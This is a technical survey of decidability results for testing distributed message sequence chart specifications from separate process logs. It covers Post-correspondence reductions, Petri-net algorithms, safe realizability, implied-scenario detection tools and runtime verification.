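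Bhateja and colleagues went through this proof and found that the modified problem stays undecidable under three extra assumptions:

- Every word has between one and four letters.
- The word $w_1$ is an initial part of $v_1$ and at least two letters shorter.
- If there is a solution, there is one in which the bottom row stays behind the top row until the last tile, always matching the top row as far as it goes.

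The pairs $(aab, a)$ and $(b, abb)$ satisfy all three.

### Two processes observed one at a time

To prove that 1-testability is undecidable, Bhateja and colleagues translate any such set of tiles into a specification for two processes. Each word becomes a block. In the block for $v_i$, process 1 sends the number $i$ to process 2, and process 2 sends back the letters of $v_i$ one by one. The block for $w_i$ is the same, except that process 2 sends the letters of $w_i$. An allowed run starts with a block for tile 1 and then uses either top words throughout or bottom words throughout:

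$$L \;=\; M_{v_1}\{M_{v_1},\dots,M_{v_r}\}^{*} \;\cup\; M_{w_1}\{M_{w_1},\dots,M_{w_r}\}^{*}$$

Here the star means any number of blocks from the set, in any order. Every block has messages in both directions, so the specification is regular. No channel holds more than four messages in an allowed run, because no word has more than four letters and process 1 receives a whole word before it sends the next number.

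If the tiles have a solution, the run that uses its top words and the run that uses its bottom words contain the same numbers in the same order and the same letters in the same order. They differ only in where the numbers fall among the letters. The logs for the solution 1, 2 of the small example are as follows.

| | Process 1's log | Process 2's log |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed run, top words | send 1; receive a, a, b; send 2; receive b | receive 1; send a, a, b; receive 2; send b |
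| Allowed run, bottom words | send 1; receive a; send 2; receive a, b, b | receive 1; send a; receive 2; send a, b, b |
| Forbidden run | send 1; receive a; send 2; receive a, b, b | receive 1; send a, a, b; receive 2; send b |

The forbidden run combines process 1's log for the bottom words with process 2's log for the top words. It can really happen:

1. Process 1 sends the number 1.
2. Process 2 receives it and sends $a$, $a$, $b$.
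3. Process 1 receives the first $a$ and sends the number 2. The letters $a$ and $b$ are still in transit.
4. Process 1 receives these two letters. Process 2 receives the number 2 and sends $b$.
5. Process 1 receives the last $b$.

All the messages have arrived in the order they were sent, so this is a proper message sequence chart. The chart is 1-implied because each log comes from an allowed run. But the chart is not allowed, because process 1's log has one letter between the two numbers, which happens only with bottom words, and process 2's log has three, which happens only with top words.

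The translation must also turn any set of tiles without a solution into a specification with no implied runs outside it. Suppose some forbidden run is 1-implied. If both logs used top words, they would follow the same path, because process 2 receives exactly the numbers process 1 sends, in the same order. The run would then be allowed. The same is true for bottom words, so one log must use top words and the other bottom words.

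Process 1 must have the bottom words and process 2 the top words. If it were the other way round, process 1 would wait for all of $v_1$ before sending a second number, while process 2 would send only the shorter word $w_1$ and then wait for that number, so the run could never be completed. Both processes use the same numbers, because one channel carries them, and the same letters, because the other channel does, so the numbers are a solution to the puzzle.

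So the specification is 1-testable exactly when the tiles have no solution. An algorithm that decides 1-testability would solve Post's problem, which no algorithm can do.

The proof uses the growing channel as the memory of a computer, even though in the allowed runs the channel never holds more than four letters. In the example, when process 1 sends the number 2, the letters $a$ and $b$ in transit are the surplus of the top row over the bottom row after tile 1. If the tiles encode a computation, this surplus holds the current state of the simulated program, including its memory, which can become arbitrarily large. FIFO delivery matters because a channel that could deliver letters out of order would not preserve the spelling.

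### The original proof with four processes

Alur and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind, for four processes, in a 2001 conference paper. In their version of the puzzle, each row may use either $v_i$ or $w_i$ for every tile, but the two rows must use different words at least once. One row must also stay behind the other until the end.

In each block of the specification, process 1 tells process 2 the number of a tile and which of its two words to use, but tells process 4 only the number. Process 4 then tells process 3 a number and a choice of word, and process 2 sends process 3 the letters. Processes 1 and 4 make the same choice in every allowed run, but the only information that passes from processes 1 and 2 to processes 3 and 4 is the number and the letters. If different choices can spell the same text, each process can have a correct log even though the choices disagree. Finding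 out whether this can happen amounts to solving the puzzle.

Alur and colleagues state the theorem for weak realizability, which is the same as 1-testability.

### Observing all processes but one

In the two-process proof, an examiner with both logs would spot the mismatch immediately. Bhateja and colleagues prove that observing larger groups does not make the question decidable as long as the group is smaller than the whole system.

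Their construction arranges the processes in a chain. With three processes, process 3 sends the number of each tile to process 1. Process 1 then sends letters along the chain to process 3, through process 2, and an acknowledgement of each letter returns by the same route. The specification allows three kinds of run:

- Every letter travels the whole chain, and the letters spell top words.
- Every letter travels the whole chain, and the letters spell bottom words.
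- The chain splits at process 2. Process 1 sends top words to process 2, which acknowledges them itself, and process 2 separately sends bottom words to process 3.

In the forbidden run for the solution 1, 2, process 3 sends the number 1, and the letter $a$ travels along the chain and back. This completes the bottom word $a$, so process 3 sends the number 2. The number waits in the channel while the letters $a$ and $b$ travel along the chain. Process 1 has then finished the top word $aab$ and receives the number 2. The final letter $b$ completes both rows.

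An examiner who leaves out process 3's log sees a correct run with top words, and an examiner who leaves out process 1's log sees a correct run with bottom words. An examiner who leaves out process 2's log sees process 1 handle top words and process 3 handle bottom words, which is correct for a split run. Process 2's log would show that it passed every letter on, so the chain did not split, but this helps only alongside both neighbours' logs. Every pair of logs therefore matches an allowed run, although the full run is forbidden.

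In a longer chain, the specification includes runs that split at each intermediate process, so whichever process the examiner leaves out, some allowed run matches all the others. Bhateja and colleagues also show that, conversely, any forbidden run that passes these checks contains a solution to the puzzle. Therefore, $k$-testability is undecidable for $n$ processes and any group size from 2 to $n-1$, even when no channel in an allowed run ever holds more than one message. In the implied runs, the numbers accumulate in the channel from the last process to the first.

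Even if a designer observes groups of $n-1$ processes, no general method can determine whether some violations of the specification could still go undetected. To rule this out, the designer would have to show by some other means that the specification is $(n-1)$-testable.

### Messages without contents

In all these proofs, the messages contain numbers and letters. If messages are blank, a log records only who sent something to whom, and in what order. The question then becomes decidable when one process is observed at a time. Bhateja and colleagues find that it remains undecidable when larger groups are observed, because processes can encode contents in the pattern of their messages.

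They number the letters of the alphabet and encode each letter as a pattern of blank messages between two neighbours in the chain, in which the number of repetitions gives the letter's number. An examiner who sees both neighbours can read the pattern unambiguously. The tile numbers that the last process sends to the first need a similar code, for which they add one more process. An examiner who sees both the last process and the added one can read these numbers.

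Published claims about this result differ slightly. The introduction of the 2007 paper states that with blank messages $k$-testability is undecidable for every $k$ from 2 to $n-1$. The theorem in the body covers only $k$ from 2 to $n-2$, and the paper only sketches its proof. Gastin repeated the wider claim in his 2008 talk without a separate proof. The additional process may explain the gap, because a chain of $n-1$ processes gives undecidability for groups of $n-2$, and adding one more process brings the total to $n$ without enlarging the groups.

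The difference matters most for small systems. With three processes, the range in the theorem is empty, so the theorem does not cover pairs of logs. It is safer to read the theorem as starting at four processes observed in pairs, and to treat the case of all processes but one as a claim with no published argument.

### The results side by side

All the results in the table concern regular specifications. The channel bounds apply to the allowed runs, not to the implied ones.

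| Source | Number of processes | Group size | Channel bound | Message contents | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues (2001 conference version) | 4 | 1 | Bounded, no figure stated | Numbers, choices and letters | Full |
| Bhateja and colleagues | Any $n \ge 2$ | 1 | 4 | Numbers and letters | Full |
| Bhateja and colleagues | Any $n \ge 3$ | 1 | 1 | Numbers and letters | Remark that the chain proof can be adapted |
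| Bhateja and colleagues | Any $n \ge 3$ | 2 to $n-1$ | 1 | Numbers and letters | Full |
| Bhateja and colleagues | Any $n \ge 4$ | 2 to $n-2$ | Some constant | Blank | Sketch |
| Bhateja and colleagues (introduction); Gastin | Any $n \ge 3$ | $n-1$ | Not stated for this case | Blank | None given |

Two processes are the fewest for which the question makes sense, and one is the lowest possible channel bound in a system that sends messages. The question can therefore be undecidable even for small systems with tightly bounded channels. However, the proofs rely on specifications with loops, since a finite list of charts can imply only finitely many runs.

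### Narrower and wider questions

A designer may only want to exclude a particular kind of accident, rather than every implied run. For example, no run should have one agent's log record an approval while another agent's log records a refusal. This condition combines two statements, each about a single process's log. Alur and colleagues prove that checking even such conditions is undecidable over the closure of a regular specification. They reuse the four-process construction and ask whether there is an implied run in which process 1 always chooses bottom words and process 4 always chooses top words. There is one exactly if the puzzle has a solution.

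Comparing each log separately quickly shows whether a single recorded run belongs to the closure, but no algorithm can tell in general whether the closure contains any run of a given kind.

Specifications that are not regular bring further obstacles. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso, 2025) reports that realisability is undecidable in general even for synchronous communication, where no message is in transit. Its definition of realisability also requires that the system cannot deadlock, so it is not quite the same as 1-testability. Still, the result may seem to contradict Bhateja and colleagues' statement that the synchronous problem is decidable.

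The two statements are about different specifications. Di Giusto and colleagues allow graphs that are not regular, such as the four-process loop in the first section of this report. For some of these graphs, no other graph describes exactly the forbidden runs. If someone supplies a graph that does, they can decide realisability. So undecidability has two separate sources, the specification and the queues that grow in the implied runs, and regularity removes only the first.

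When the specification itself has unbounded channels, even the simpler question of whether it has any run can be undecidable. In *High-Level Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Fortin and Gastin (2025) study graphs in which one node may contain a send and a later node its receive. A path through such a graph gives a run only if all the sends and receives match up. They prove that no algorithm can tell for every such graph whether it has a run, even within a class of graphs that they can always translate into working programs. The graphs in the rest of this section avoid this problem because each message is sent and received within a single node.

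Undecidability is not peculiar to message sequence charts either, since a similar limit applies to testers placed at separate interfaces of one system.

### What a search can and cannot find

We can still settle particular cases of an undecidable question, as the power plant and the three senders show. For regular specifications, a computer given enough time can find every failure of $k$-testability. The argument for this is original to this report, but it uses only standard constructions with finite automata.

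The computer goes through all possible runs in order of size. There are finitely many of each size, because the numbers of processes and message types are fixed. For each run $M$ it does the following:

1. It checks whether $M$ is allowed, by giving one linear ordering of $M$ to the automaton for the specification.
2. For each group of $k$ processes, it builds a second automaton that accepts an ordering exactly when the group's logs are the same as in $M$. This automaton only has to keep track of a position in each log. The computer then checks whether the two automata accept any ordering in common. If they do, some allowed run matches $M$ on this group.
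3. If $M$ is forbidden and every group has a match, the computer reports $M$ as a failure and stops.

Each check finishes, so if the specification is not $k$-testable, the search eventually reaches a forbidden run that proves it. If the specification is $k$-testable, the search never stops. While the search is still running, the designer knows only that the runs examined so far contain no failure.

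Searching by channel capacity is more efficient than searching by size. Bhateja and colleagues observe that for any fixed bound $B$, the $k$-implied runs whose channels never hold more than $B$ messages form a regular set, so a program can check all of them at once, however long they are. It can repeat the check for $B = 1$, $B = 2$, and so on. Each check gives a definite answer for that capacity, but there may always be a failure that needs a larger capacity.

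No program can work out in advance, for every graph, how far the designer needs to search. If one could compute an upper limit on the size of a graph's smallest failure, the computer could stop searching at that limit and the question would be decidable. Because the question is undecidable, any limit that a program could compute from the graph will be too low for some graphs. A search up to a million events that finds no failure is therefore not, on its own, a reason to believe that the specification is $k$-testable.

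There is also no sound formal system that can prove $k$-testability for every regular specification that has it. If there were, a computer could search for a failure and for a proof at the same time, and one of the two searches would always succeed. This would decide whether any regular specification is $k$-testable, which no algorithm can do.

The search does give some information about the smallest $k$ that suffices. A designer can run it in parallel for all group sizes from 1 to $n-1$. Each failure rules out that group size and all smaller ones, because larger groups never do worse. The lower bound on $k$ rises as the search finds failures at larger sizes and eventually reaches the right value, but the designer can't tell from the search when this has happened.

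Whether a check terminates can depend on the method. The tiles $(aab, a)$ and $(ab, ab)$ have no solution, so the two-process specification built from them is 1-testable, but a search through ever longer runs would go on forever. However, the two projected programs can never have more than a few letters in transit before they get stuck or finish. A program that explored their joint states, instead of listing runs, would eventually cover them all and could certify the specification.

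## Cases in which the question can be decided

The undecidability proofs for single logs rely on four conditions: specifications with loops, messages with contents, queues that can grow in the implied runs, and a definition that ignores deadlock. If any one is missing, an algorithm can decide the question for an examiner who reads one log at a time. Each restriction has a drawback, and most of the algorithms do not extend to groups of logs.

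### Finite lists of runs

Suppose the specification is a list of $m$ charts for $n$ processes. An implied run takes each process's log from one of the charts, so there are at most $m^n$ combinations to try. For each combination, a computer checks whether the logs fit together into a proper chart and whether that chart is already on the list. The power plant has two charts and four processes, so there are 16 combinations, but they produce only four different runs, which make up its closure.

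With twenty charts and ten agents, there are about ten trillion combinations. Alur and colleagues report that 1-testability is coNP-complete for finite lists. A single implied run proves a failure and is quick to check, but every known method of finding one or ruling one out takes exponential time in the worst case.

Checking the same candidates also decides $k$-testability for every $k$. Any $k$-implied run is also 1-implied, so the computer only has to compare each forbidden candidate with the charts on every group of $k$ agents. Alur and colleagues proved that searching the closure for one particular accident is coNP-complete for a finite list. The same problem is undecidable for regular specifications with loops.

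A finite list can't describe unlimited repetition. A designer can cap the number of rounds and list every possibility, but twenty rounds with two options each already give more than a million charts.

### Blank messages and Petri nets

Bhateja and colleagues found an algorithm for regular specifications in which each channel carries only one type of message. The power plant is an example, because Client 1 sends only "inc" and Client 2 sends only "double". Only the number of messages in each channel matters in such a system, and a Petri net can track it. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. A marking gives the number of tokens in every place.

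The construction goes as follows:

1. For each process, build a finite automaton that accepts exactly its logs from the allowed runs.
2. Make a place for every state of every automaton. Each process has one token, which marks its current state.
3. Make a place for every channel. Its tokens are the messages in transit.
4. For every step in which $p$ sends to $q$, add a transition that moves $p$'s token to its new state and puts a token in the channel from $p$ to $q$.
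5. For every step in which $q$ receives from $p$, add a transition that moves $q$'s token and removes a token from that channel. It cannot fire if the channel is empty.
6. Start with every process in its initial state and all channels empty. A marking is final if every process is in an accepting state and all channels are empty.

The transition sequences that lead from the initial marking to a final marking are exactly the linear orderings of the 1-implied runs. If messages had contents, the net would also have to preserve their order, which is impossible with identical tokens.

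In the growing-channel example, $p$ sends a message and $q$ replies once or twice. The automaton for $p$ has three states: ready to start a block, waiting for a reply, and one reply received. After one reply, $p$ can either receive a second or treat the block as finished and send again. The automaton for $q$ has the same shape with sends and receives swapped. The net therefore has eight places, three for each process and one for each channel. No channel ever holds more than two messages in an allowed run, so the bound $B$ is 2.

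The algorithm first checks for channel overflow. When a run first exceeds the bound, one channel holds $B+1$ messages and no other holds more than $B$. Only finitely many markings fit this description, 54 in the example. For each, the algorithm checks whether the net can reach it from the start and then continue to a final marking. If this is possible for at least one marking, some complete 1-implied run overfills a channel. No allowed run does that, so the specification is not 1-testable.

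One of the 54 markings is reachable like this:

| Events | State of $p$ | State of $q$ | In transit, $p$ to $q$ | In transit, $q$ to $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ready | Ready | 0 | 0 |
| $p$ sends; $q$ receives and replies twice | Waiting | Ready | 0 | 2 |
| $p$ takes a reply, sends, takes a reply, sends | Waiting | Ready | 2 | 0 |
| $q$ receives one message and replies twice | Waiting | Ready | 1 | 2 |
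| $p$ takes a reply, sends, takes a reply, sends | Waiting | Ready | 3 | 0 |

The net can still reach a final marking from the last row, because the backlog shrinks once $q$ sends only single replies. The specification is therefore not 1-testable.

If no complete run overflows, the algorithm looks for extra runs within the bound. It explores every marking with at most $B$ messages in each channel, and the example has at most 81 such markings. This gives a finite automaton for the 1-implied runs that stay within the bound, which the algorithm compares with the automaton for the specification. The example fails this check too. If $p$'s log has a single block followed by a double one, and $q$'s log has them in the opposite order, the two logs combine into a forbidden run of five messages.

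Bhateja and colleagues also show how to decide whether the closure is regular, which matters to a designer who wants to accept all the implied runs. The closure is regular exactly when only finitely many markings lie on a path from the start to a final marking. The growing channel produces infinitely many such markings, so its closure is not regular.

Mathematicians have known since the early 1980s that Petri-net reachability is decidable. Only in 2021 did they establish that it is Ackermann-complete, which means the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. This bound applies to Petri nets in general, and nets built from specifications may be easier.

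The method has some use even when messages have contents, because a designer can erase the contents and test the pattern of communication alone. If the erased specification is 1-testable, every implied run of the original has the communication pattern of some allowed run, so only its contents can be wrong. Bhateja and colleagues also cite a result by Morin that 1-testability is decidable for messages with contents if channels need not preserve message order.

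### Treating deadlock as a failure

A specification is safely realizable if separate programs can produce exactly the allowed runs and never reach a state from which they cannot finish. Alur and colleagues express this as two conditions:

- If every log in a partial run is the beginning of some allowed log, the partial run is the beginning of an allowed run.
- If a complete run is the beginning of an allowed run, and each of its logs is a complete log from some allowed run, the run is itself allowed.

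Suppose the two processes that send each other a preference now choose between 1 and 2, and the specification allows only the runs in which they agree. This specification is 1-testable, but it is not safely realizable because it fails the first condition. If one process sends 1 and the other sends 2, each process's log so far is the beginning of an allowed log, but no allowed run begins with these two sends.

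The Planner's review workflow is also 1-testable but not safely realizable, because an Orchestrator that finalises without the critique can never complete the run. The test for safe realizability would therefore have detected that the reviewer was being ignored.

Safe realizability is the stronger property, yet it is decidable for locally synchronized graphs. In the allowed runs of such a graph, the number of messages in each channel stays within a known limit. Once the separate programs exceed this limit, they have left the specification. If they can still finish, they complete a forbidden run; otherwise they are deadlocked. Both are failures of safe realizability, so the search can stop there. In the growing-channel example, it stops at the last row of the table. A search for failures of 1-testability would have to continue, because only a completed forbidden run counts as a failure.

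The algorithm builds the projected programs and searches first for an overfull channel, then for a deadlock. If it finds neither, it compares the joint behaviour of the programs with the specification. The two searches need polynomial space, and the comparison needs exponential space. Alur and colleagues proved the problem PSPACE-hard but did not close the gap between this lower bound and the exponential-space upper bound. For finite lists of runs, safe realizability can be checked in polynomial time.

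This gives the examiner a one-sided test of 1-testability. A safely realizable specification is always 1-testable, because its programs produce every allowed run and nothing else. A specification that is not safely realizable may still be 1-testable, as the 1-or-2 example is.

### A fixed limit on the channels

Bhateja and colleagues suggest assuming that channels have finite capacity, as queues in real systems do. If no channel can hold more than $B$ messages, the projected programs have finitely many joint states, even when messages have contents, so a computer can explore them all and compare the complete runs with the specification. But the number of states can be very large. Four agents have twelve channels between them. With five message types and $B = 2$, each channel has 31 possible contents, which gives almost $10^{18}$ combinations before counting the agents' own states. Most of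 these will be unreachable, but the computer still has to find the reachable ones.

The answer applies to a real system only if its channels cannot exceed $B$. Suppose two agents exchange batches of ten identical messages. Either may go first, and the other must receive the whole batch before sending its own. If each channel has room for nine messages and a sender waits when the channel is full, two agents that both go first will block each other. That forbidden run can never finish, so separate logs are enough to check complete runs. With room for ten messages, both batches fit in transit, and each log shows ten sends followed by ten receives, as it would if only that agent had gone first. Enlarging the channels can therefore make a system impossible to check from separate logs, even if the agents do not change.

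If a full channel discards messages instead of making the sender wait, the guarantee does not apply either, because the model assumes reliable channels.

### Handshakes and synchronised phases

In handshake communication, sender and receiver act at the same moment, so two agents that both try to send first wait for each other and their messages cannot cross. The 1-testability of regular specifications is decidable in this synchronous case, which Bhateja and colleagues attribute to Thiagarajan. The drawback is that an agent cannot hand over a task until the recipient is ready to take it.

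In *Anchored Concatenation of MSCs*, Mukund, Narayan Kumar and colleagues (2005) propose a compromise. Messages remain asynchronous within each node of the graph, but all the processes that took part in a node must synchronise before any of them starts another. Other processes do not have to wait. Each node therefore ends with a joint event that no message between its participants can cross.

No channel can then hold more messages than a process handles in one phase, even if the processes follow different paths through the graph. Mukund and colleagues show that the closure is therefore regular for every graph. If the graph is also locally synchronized, the specification is regular too, and a computer can compare the automata for the closure and the specification. For arbitrary graphs, the question remains undecidable.

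When any phase may follow any other, they prove that checking the phases as a finite list is enough. Phases repair the growing-channel example because a single block in $p$'s log has one reply and a double block in $q$'s log has two, so the blocks cannot belong to the same phase. Phases do not prevent every implied run, because two processes that may both send first can still have their messages cross within a phase. The team also has to implement the synchronisation, for example with a coordinator that waits for a "done" message from each participant before releasing them all.

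### Why the methods fail for groups

The search by increasing channel capacity relied on a remark by Bhateja and colleagues, given without proof, that the $k$-implied runs within a fixed bound form a regular set. The remark is true for $k = 1$ but false for $k = 2$.

The difficulty already appears with three processes. Suppose $r$ exchanges messages alternately with $p$ and $q$, starting with $p$, for a whole number of rounds. The logs of $p$ and $q$ have the same number of entries but don't show how those entries were interleaved. In the full run, $r$ keeps $p$ and $q$ in step, but the group observation leaves $r$ out. As with the four-process loop in the first section, no finite automaton can then keep track of how far one is ahead of the other.

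This makes the problem undecidable, and not merely harder. The following construction, which does not come from the literature, again uses Post's tiles. Processes $a$ and $a'$ pass letters to each other, and $b$ and $b'$ pass tile numbers. The recipient acknowledges every message before the next one goes out. A link is an acknowledged message between a member of one pair and a member of the other. The specification allows these runs:

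- Only one pair is active, and it can pass anything.
- There is a link between $a'$ and $b'$ for every tile, and the letters spell the tiles' top words.
- There is a link between $a$ and $b$ for every tile, and the letters spell the tiles' bottom words.
- There is a link after every letter and number, either always between $a$ and $b'$ or always between $a'$ and $b$, and the letters and numbers are arbitrary.

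Now consider a run in which both pairs are active but there are no links. It is forbidden. An examiner who sees two logs at a time finds the following:

| Logs | Matching allowed run | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $a'$ | Only letters | None |
| $b$ and $b'$ | Only numbers | None |
| $a$ and $b$ | Links between $a'$ and $b'$ | The letters spell the top words |
| $a'$ and $b'$ | Links between $a$ and $b$ | The letters spell the bottom words |
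| $a$ and $b'$ | Links between $a'$ and $b$ | None |
| $a'$ and $b$ | Links between $a$ and $b'$ | None |

The run passes all six checks exactly when the numbers are a solution to the puzzle. With the tiles from the small example, it passes if its numbers are 1, 2 and its letters are $aabb$. No other forbidden run can pass. If a run contains links, the two linked logs together show which kind of run it is, and each linked process's log determines its partner's log. So the specification is 2-testable exactly when the tiles have no solution.

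No channel in any of these runs ever holds more than one message, so limiting channel capacity does not make the question decidable. The construction also works with handshakes, and when each exchange is a separate synchronised phase.

The search by rising channel capacity gives definite answers only for single logs. For larger groups of logs, the slower search by size still finds every failure. A designer can also get a definite answer by limiting the length of runs, which leaves a finite number to check.

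A bounded check works for pairs if every two agents active in the same loop also send each other messages directly within that loop. Their two logs then contain enough of the order of events for a finite automaton to follow. In a large team, this would require a great many messages.

### Detection tools

*Detecting Implied Scenarios in MSCs Using LTSA* (Uchitel, Kramer and Magee, 2001) presents one of the first tools to handle graphs with loops. The tool assumes handshakes and reads one process at a time. The paper's example is a steam boiler controller. A control unit switches a sensor on and off, the sensor writes pressure readings to a database, and the control unit queries the database and sends commands to an actuator. Each time the sensor comes on, it is supposed to store a reading before the control unit makes a query.

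The tool found this sequence: sensor on, reading stored, sensor off, sensor on, query. The control unit then acts on a reading from before the restart. Neither the control unit nor the database has the information to prevent this, because the control unit cannot observe when the sensor stores a reading and the database cannot observe when the sensor restarts.

To find such runs, the tool builds a state machine for each component from its part of the charts and combines these machines. It also builds a separate machine that accepts allowed behaviour up to the point where the system would start repeating itself. A model checker called LTSA then looks for a sequence that the combined components can perform but the separate machine rejects. Uchitel and colleagues tried the tool on two versions of the boiler and a cash machine. The combined models had 11, 21 and 32 states, and the final check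 took less than a tenth of a second on a 300 MHz computer.

Uchitel and colleagues also state a theorem that their check is complete, meaning that a specification that passes has no implied runs. *Characterization of Implied Scenarios as Families of Common Behavior* (de Melo, 2018) cites a later proof by Chakraborty and colleagues that detecting implied runs is undecidable for general graphs. The theorem is hard to reconcile with this proof, because Uchitel and colleagues do not require their graphs to be locally synchronized. The runs that the tool reports can be checked individually, so it is safer to trust them than to take a clean result as proof that no implied runs exist.

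A designer may also face too many reports. de Melo changed the tool to collect implied runs without asking the user after each one, and applied it to seven published specifications with a target of up to 500 runs each. He then shortened each run by cutting the messages between repeats of the same message, which left 81 distinct "common behaviours". He measured how similar these were with an algorithm for aligning DNA sequences and grouped them with a clustering method. He then inspected the groups by hand and wrote a constraint for each underlying cause.

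| System | Implied runs collected | Collection time | Common behaviours | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger transport | 9 | 4 s | 9 | 3 |
| Boiler | 500 | 7 h 36 min | 2 | 2 |
| Cruise control | 500 | 9 h 27 min | 18 | 3 |
| Online ordering | 417 | 14 h 26 min | 21 | 1 |
| Mobile phone network | 357 | 5 h 28 min | 16 | 1 |
| Semantic search agents | 6 | 3 s | 6 | 1 |
| Smart cameras | 9 | 4 s | 9 | 3 |
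| Total | 1,798 | About 37 h | 81 | 14 |

All 357 runs in the phone network occurred because the caller and the network could both begin ending the same call, although the specification allows only one of them to do so. A single constraint, which permits only one release per call, blocked all of these runs.

The total of 1,798 is a poor measure of how many different faults there were. The boiler's 500 runs contained only two common behaviours, and the tool stopped at 500 runs only because that was its target. It ran out of memory on the ordering system and the phone network before reaching that target. For each of the four larger systems, the first 100 runs contained all the common behaviours, and collecting these runs for all four took less than 24 minutes.

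De Melo tested the constraints by replaying the collected runs and a sample of the expected runs. The final constraints blocked all the collected runs and allowed all the sampled expected ones. The replay was worth doing because his first constraint for the search agents also blocked one of their two intended behaviours. But the tool could not search for new implied runs once he had added constraints by hand, so others may remain. He also treated every implied run as a fault, although some may have been acceptable behaviour that the designers forgot to include.

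The constraints are also easier to add to a model than to a real system. Each is an extra state machine that takes part in every component's messages and can block them. Separate programs that exchange only the specified messages cannot enforce such a constraint. In the phone network, for example, the designers would still have to add a message or a coordinator so that the caller's side and the network's side could agree on who ends the call.

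## Checking and testing with separate local logs

A designer who cannot establish that a specification is $k$-testable can still check actual runs by collecting the logs of all the processes and comparing them together. If the logs are complete and the channels are first-in-first-out, the pooled logs determine the chart, so an implied run, such as the mixed run at the power plant, no longer passes. The undecidability results don't prevent this check, because the examiner checks only one finite run, not every run that the specification might imply.

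The examiner has to know which logs belong together. Suppose the plant has two accidents, first the mixed run and then its mirror image. If someone swaps NA's logs between the two accidents, the result looks like one correct inc-first run and one correct double-first run. The same swap turns two correct runs, one of each kind, into two false alarms. Communication protocols usually prevent this by marking every message with a session identifier.

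### What it costs to compare all the logs

Alur and colleagues give a method that goes through the graph and all the logs together, keeping a position in each log that starts at the beginning. It can move to a node if that node's chart matches the next stretch of every log, and it then advances each position past the matched stretch. The run is allowed if the method can reach a final node with every position at the end of its log.

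The cost depends on how many combinations of a node and a set of positions there are. For a graph of size $|G|$ and a run of size $|M|$ with $n$ processes, the method takes time

$$O\big(|G|\,|M|^{n}\big).$$

Four logs of 50 events each have almost seven million combinations of positions, and ten such logs have about $10^{17}$. The method visits only the combinations it can reach, which may be far fewer. But if the number of processes has no fixed limit, the problem is NP-complete.

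The proof uses a logic puzzle. Each condition in the puzzle lists three statements, such as "$x$ is true" or "$y$ is false", and the player has to choose truth values that make exactly one statement in every condition correct. Alur and colleagues translate the puzzle like this:

- Each variable has two charts, one for "true" and one for "false". Charts can follow one another in any order.
- Each condition has its own pair of processes. A chart contains a message between them if its truth value makes a statement in that condition correct.
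- Each variable also has its own pair of processes, which exchange a message in both of its charts.
- The recorded run has exactly one message in every pair.

A path through the graph produces this run only if it uses one chart for each variable and meets each condition exactly once, so finding such a path solves the puzzle.

Each log in the recorded run has a single entry that occurs on its own in some allowed run, so an examiner who reads the logs one at a time passes them all immediately. This check is less informative, but it takes less computation because the examiner can forget each log before opening the next. The work for each log is therefore added instead of multiplied, for a total of $O(|G|\,|M|)$.

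If the specification is 1-testable, the quick check is enough. Dan and Hierons accordingly find in *The Oracle Problem When Testing from MSCs* that checking takes polynomial time for safely realizable specifications, even for graphs with both choices and loops.

### Local checks first

Since the quick check is so cheap, it makes sense to run it first and compare the logs only if they all pass. Weil-Kennedy, Rammal and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata*, developed a method of this kind. Their specifications require each round of a loop to finish everywhere before the next one starts, which lets them translate a specification into a finite automaton. They also assume complete logs with session identifiers. The method works as follows:

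1. Before any run, it projects the automaton onto each process. Every step of the projection has a label that lists the parts of the full automaton it may correspond to.
2. After a run, a local verifier at each process reads the log on its projection. If the log does not fit, the verifier reports a local error and the check ends.
3. Otherwise the verifier sends a central verifier the log and all the parts of the automaton that the log may have passed through.
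4. The central verifier keeps only the parts that appear in every process's list. If no complete path is left, the run is forbidden.
5. If a path is left, the central verifier searches the remaining automaton for an ordering of all the events that agrees with every log.

If the automaton has a separate branch for each allowed run, the mixed run at the power plant would fail at step 4. UR's log leaves only the inc-first branch, NA's leaves only the double-first branch, and no complete path lies in both.

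Weil-Kennedy and colleagues compared this method with one that skips the local checks and runs the search in step 5 on the full automaton. They used four automata from a public benchmark and runs of 200 to 250 events. The table gives average times in seconds, first for the search alone and then for the method with local checks.

| Outcome | 94 states | 35 states | 15 states | 124 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
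| Allowed run | 0.13 / 9.3 | 0.10 / 9.3 | 0.10 / 9.1 | 0.51 / 10.0 |
| Error in one log (step 2) | 0.0007 / 0.0014 | 4.1 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.0002 | 0.66 / 0.32 |
| No common path (step 4) | 0.009 / 0.14 | 0.005 / 0.04 | 0.012 / 0.010 | 0.15 / 0.05 |
| No common ordering (step 5) | 1.3 / 50 | 0.23 / 9.6 | 0.006 / 25 | 0.27 / 29 |

Local checks saved time on three of the four automata when one log was wrong by itself. They made checking 19 to 94 times slower on allowed runs, and 38 to about 4,000 times slower on runs that failed only at the last step. This slowdown is odd because the last step is the same search on an automaton no larger than the original. The earlier steps can't account for it either, since runs that failed at step 4 took at most 0.14 seconds. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues don't explain the slowdown, and the most likely cause seems to be an inefficiency in their prototype.

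On these figures, a team whose runs are mostly correct is better off pooling the logs and searching. However, the local checks also identify the process at fault, a benefit the timings don't measure.

The search is quadratic in the size of an automaton that it builds from the logs. That automaton grows with the product of the log lengths, as in the method of Alur and colleagues, so the paper's description of the search as quadratic could mislead a reader.

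### Logs that stop at different moments

Without a common clock, nobody can stop all the recordings at the same moment. Suppose the Planner's log in the review workflow ends just before the Planner sends the plan to the Executor, while the Executor's log continues until after the plan arrives. Even though the agents did nothing wrong, no moment in any run matches these two logs, because a message must be sent before it can be received.

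*Dealing with observability in interaction-based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, a 2022 paper, uses the term "multi-prefix" for a set of logs in which each log is the beginning of that process's log in a single complete run. Each beginning may have any length, including zero. Someone checking truncated logs needs to know whether they are a multi-prefix of some allowed run.

Mahe, Bannour and colleagues (2020), in *A small-step approach to multi-trace checking against interactions (long version)*, start from a method for complete logs that steps through the specification and the logs together. At each step, the method takes the next entry from one of the logs, if the specification allows that event at that point, and it tries the alternatives if it gets stuck. They proved the method correct and checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

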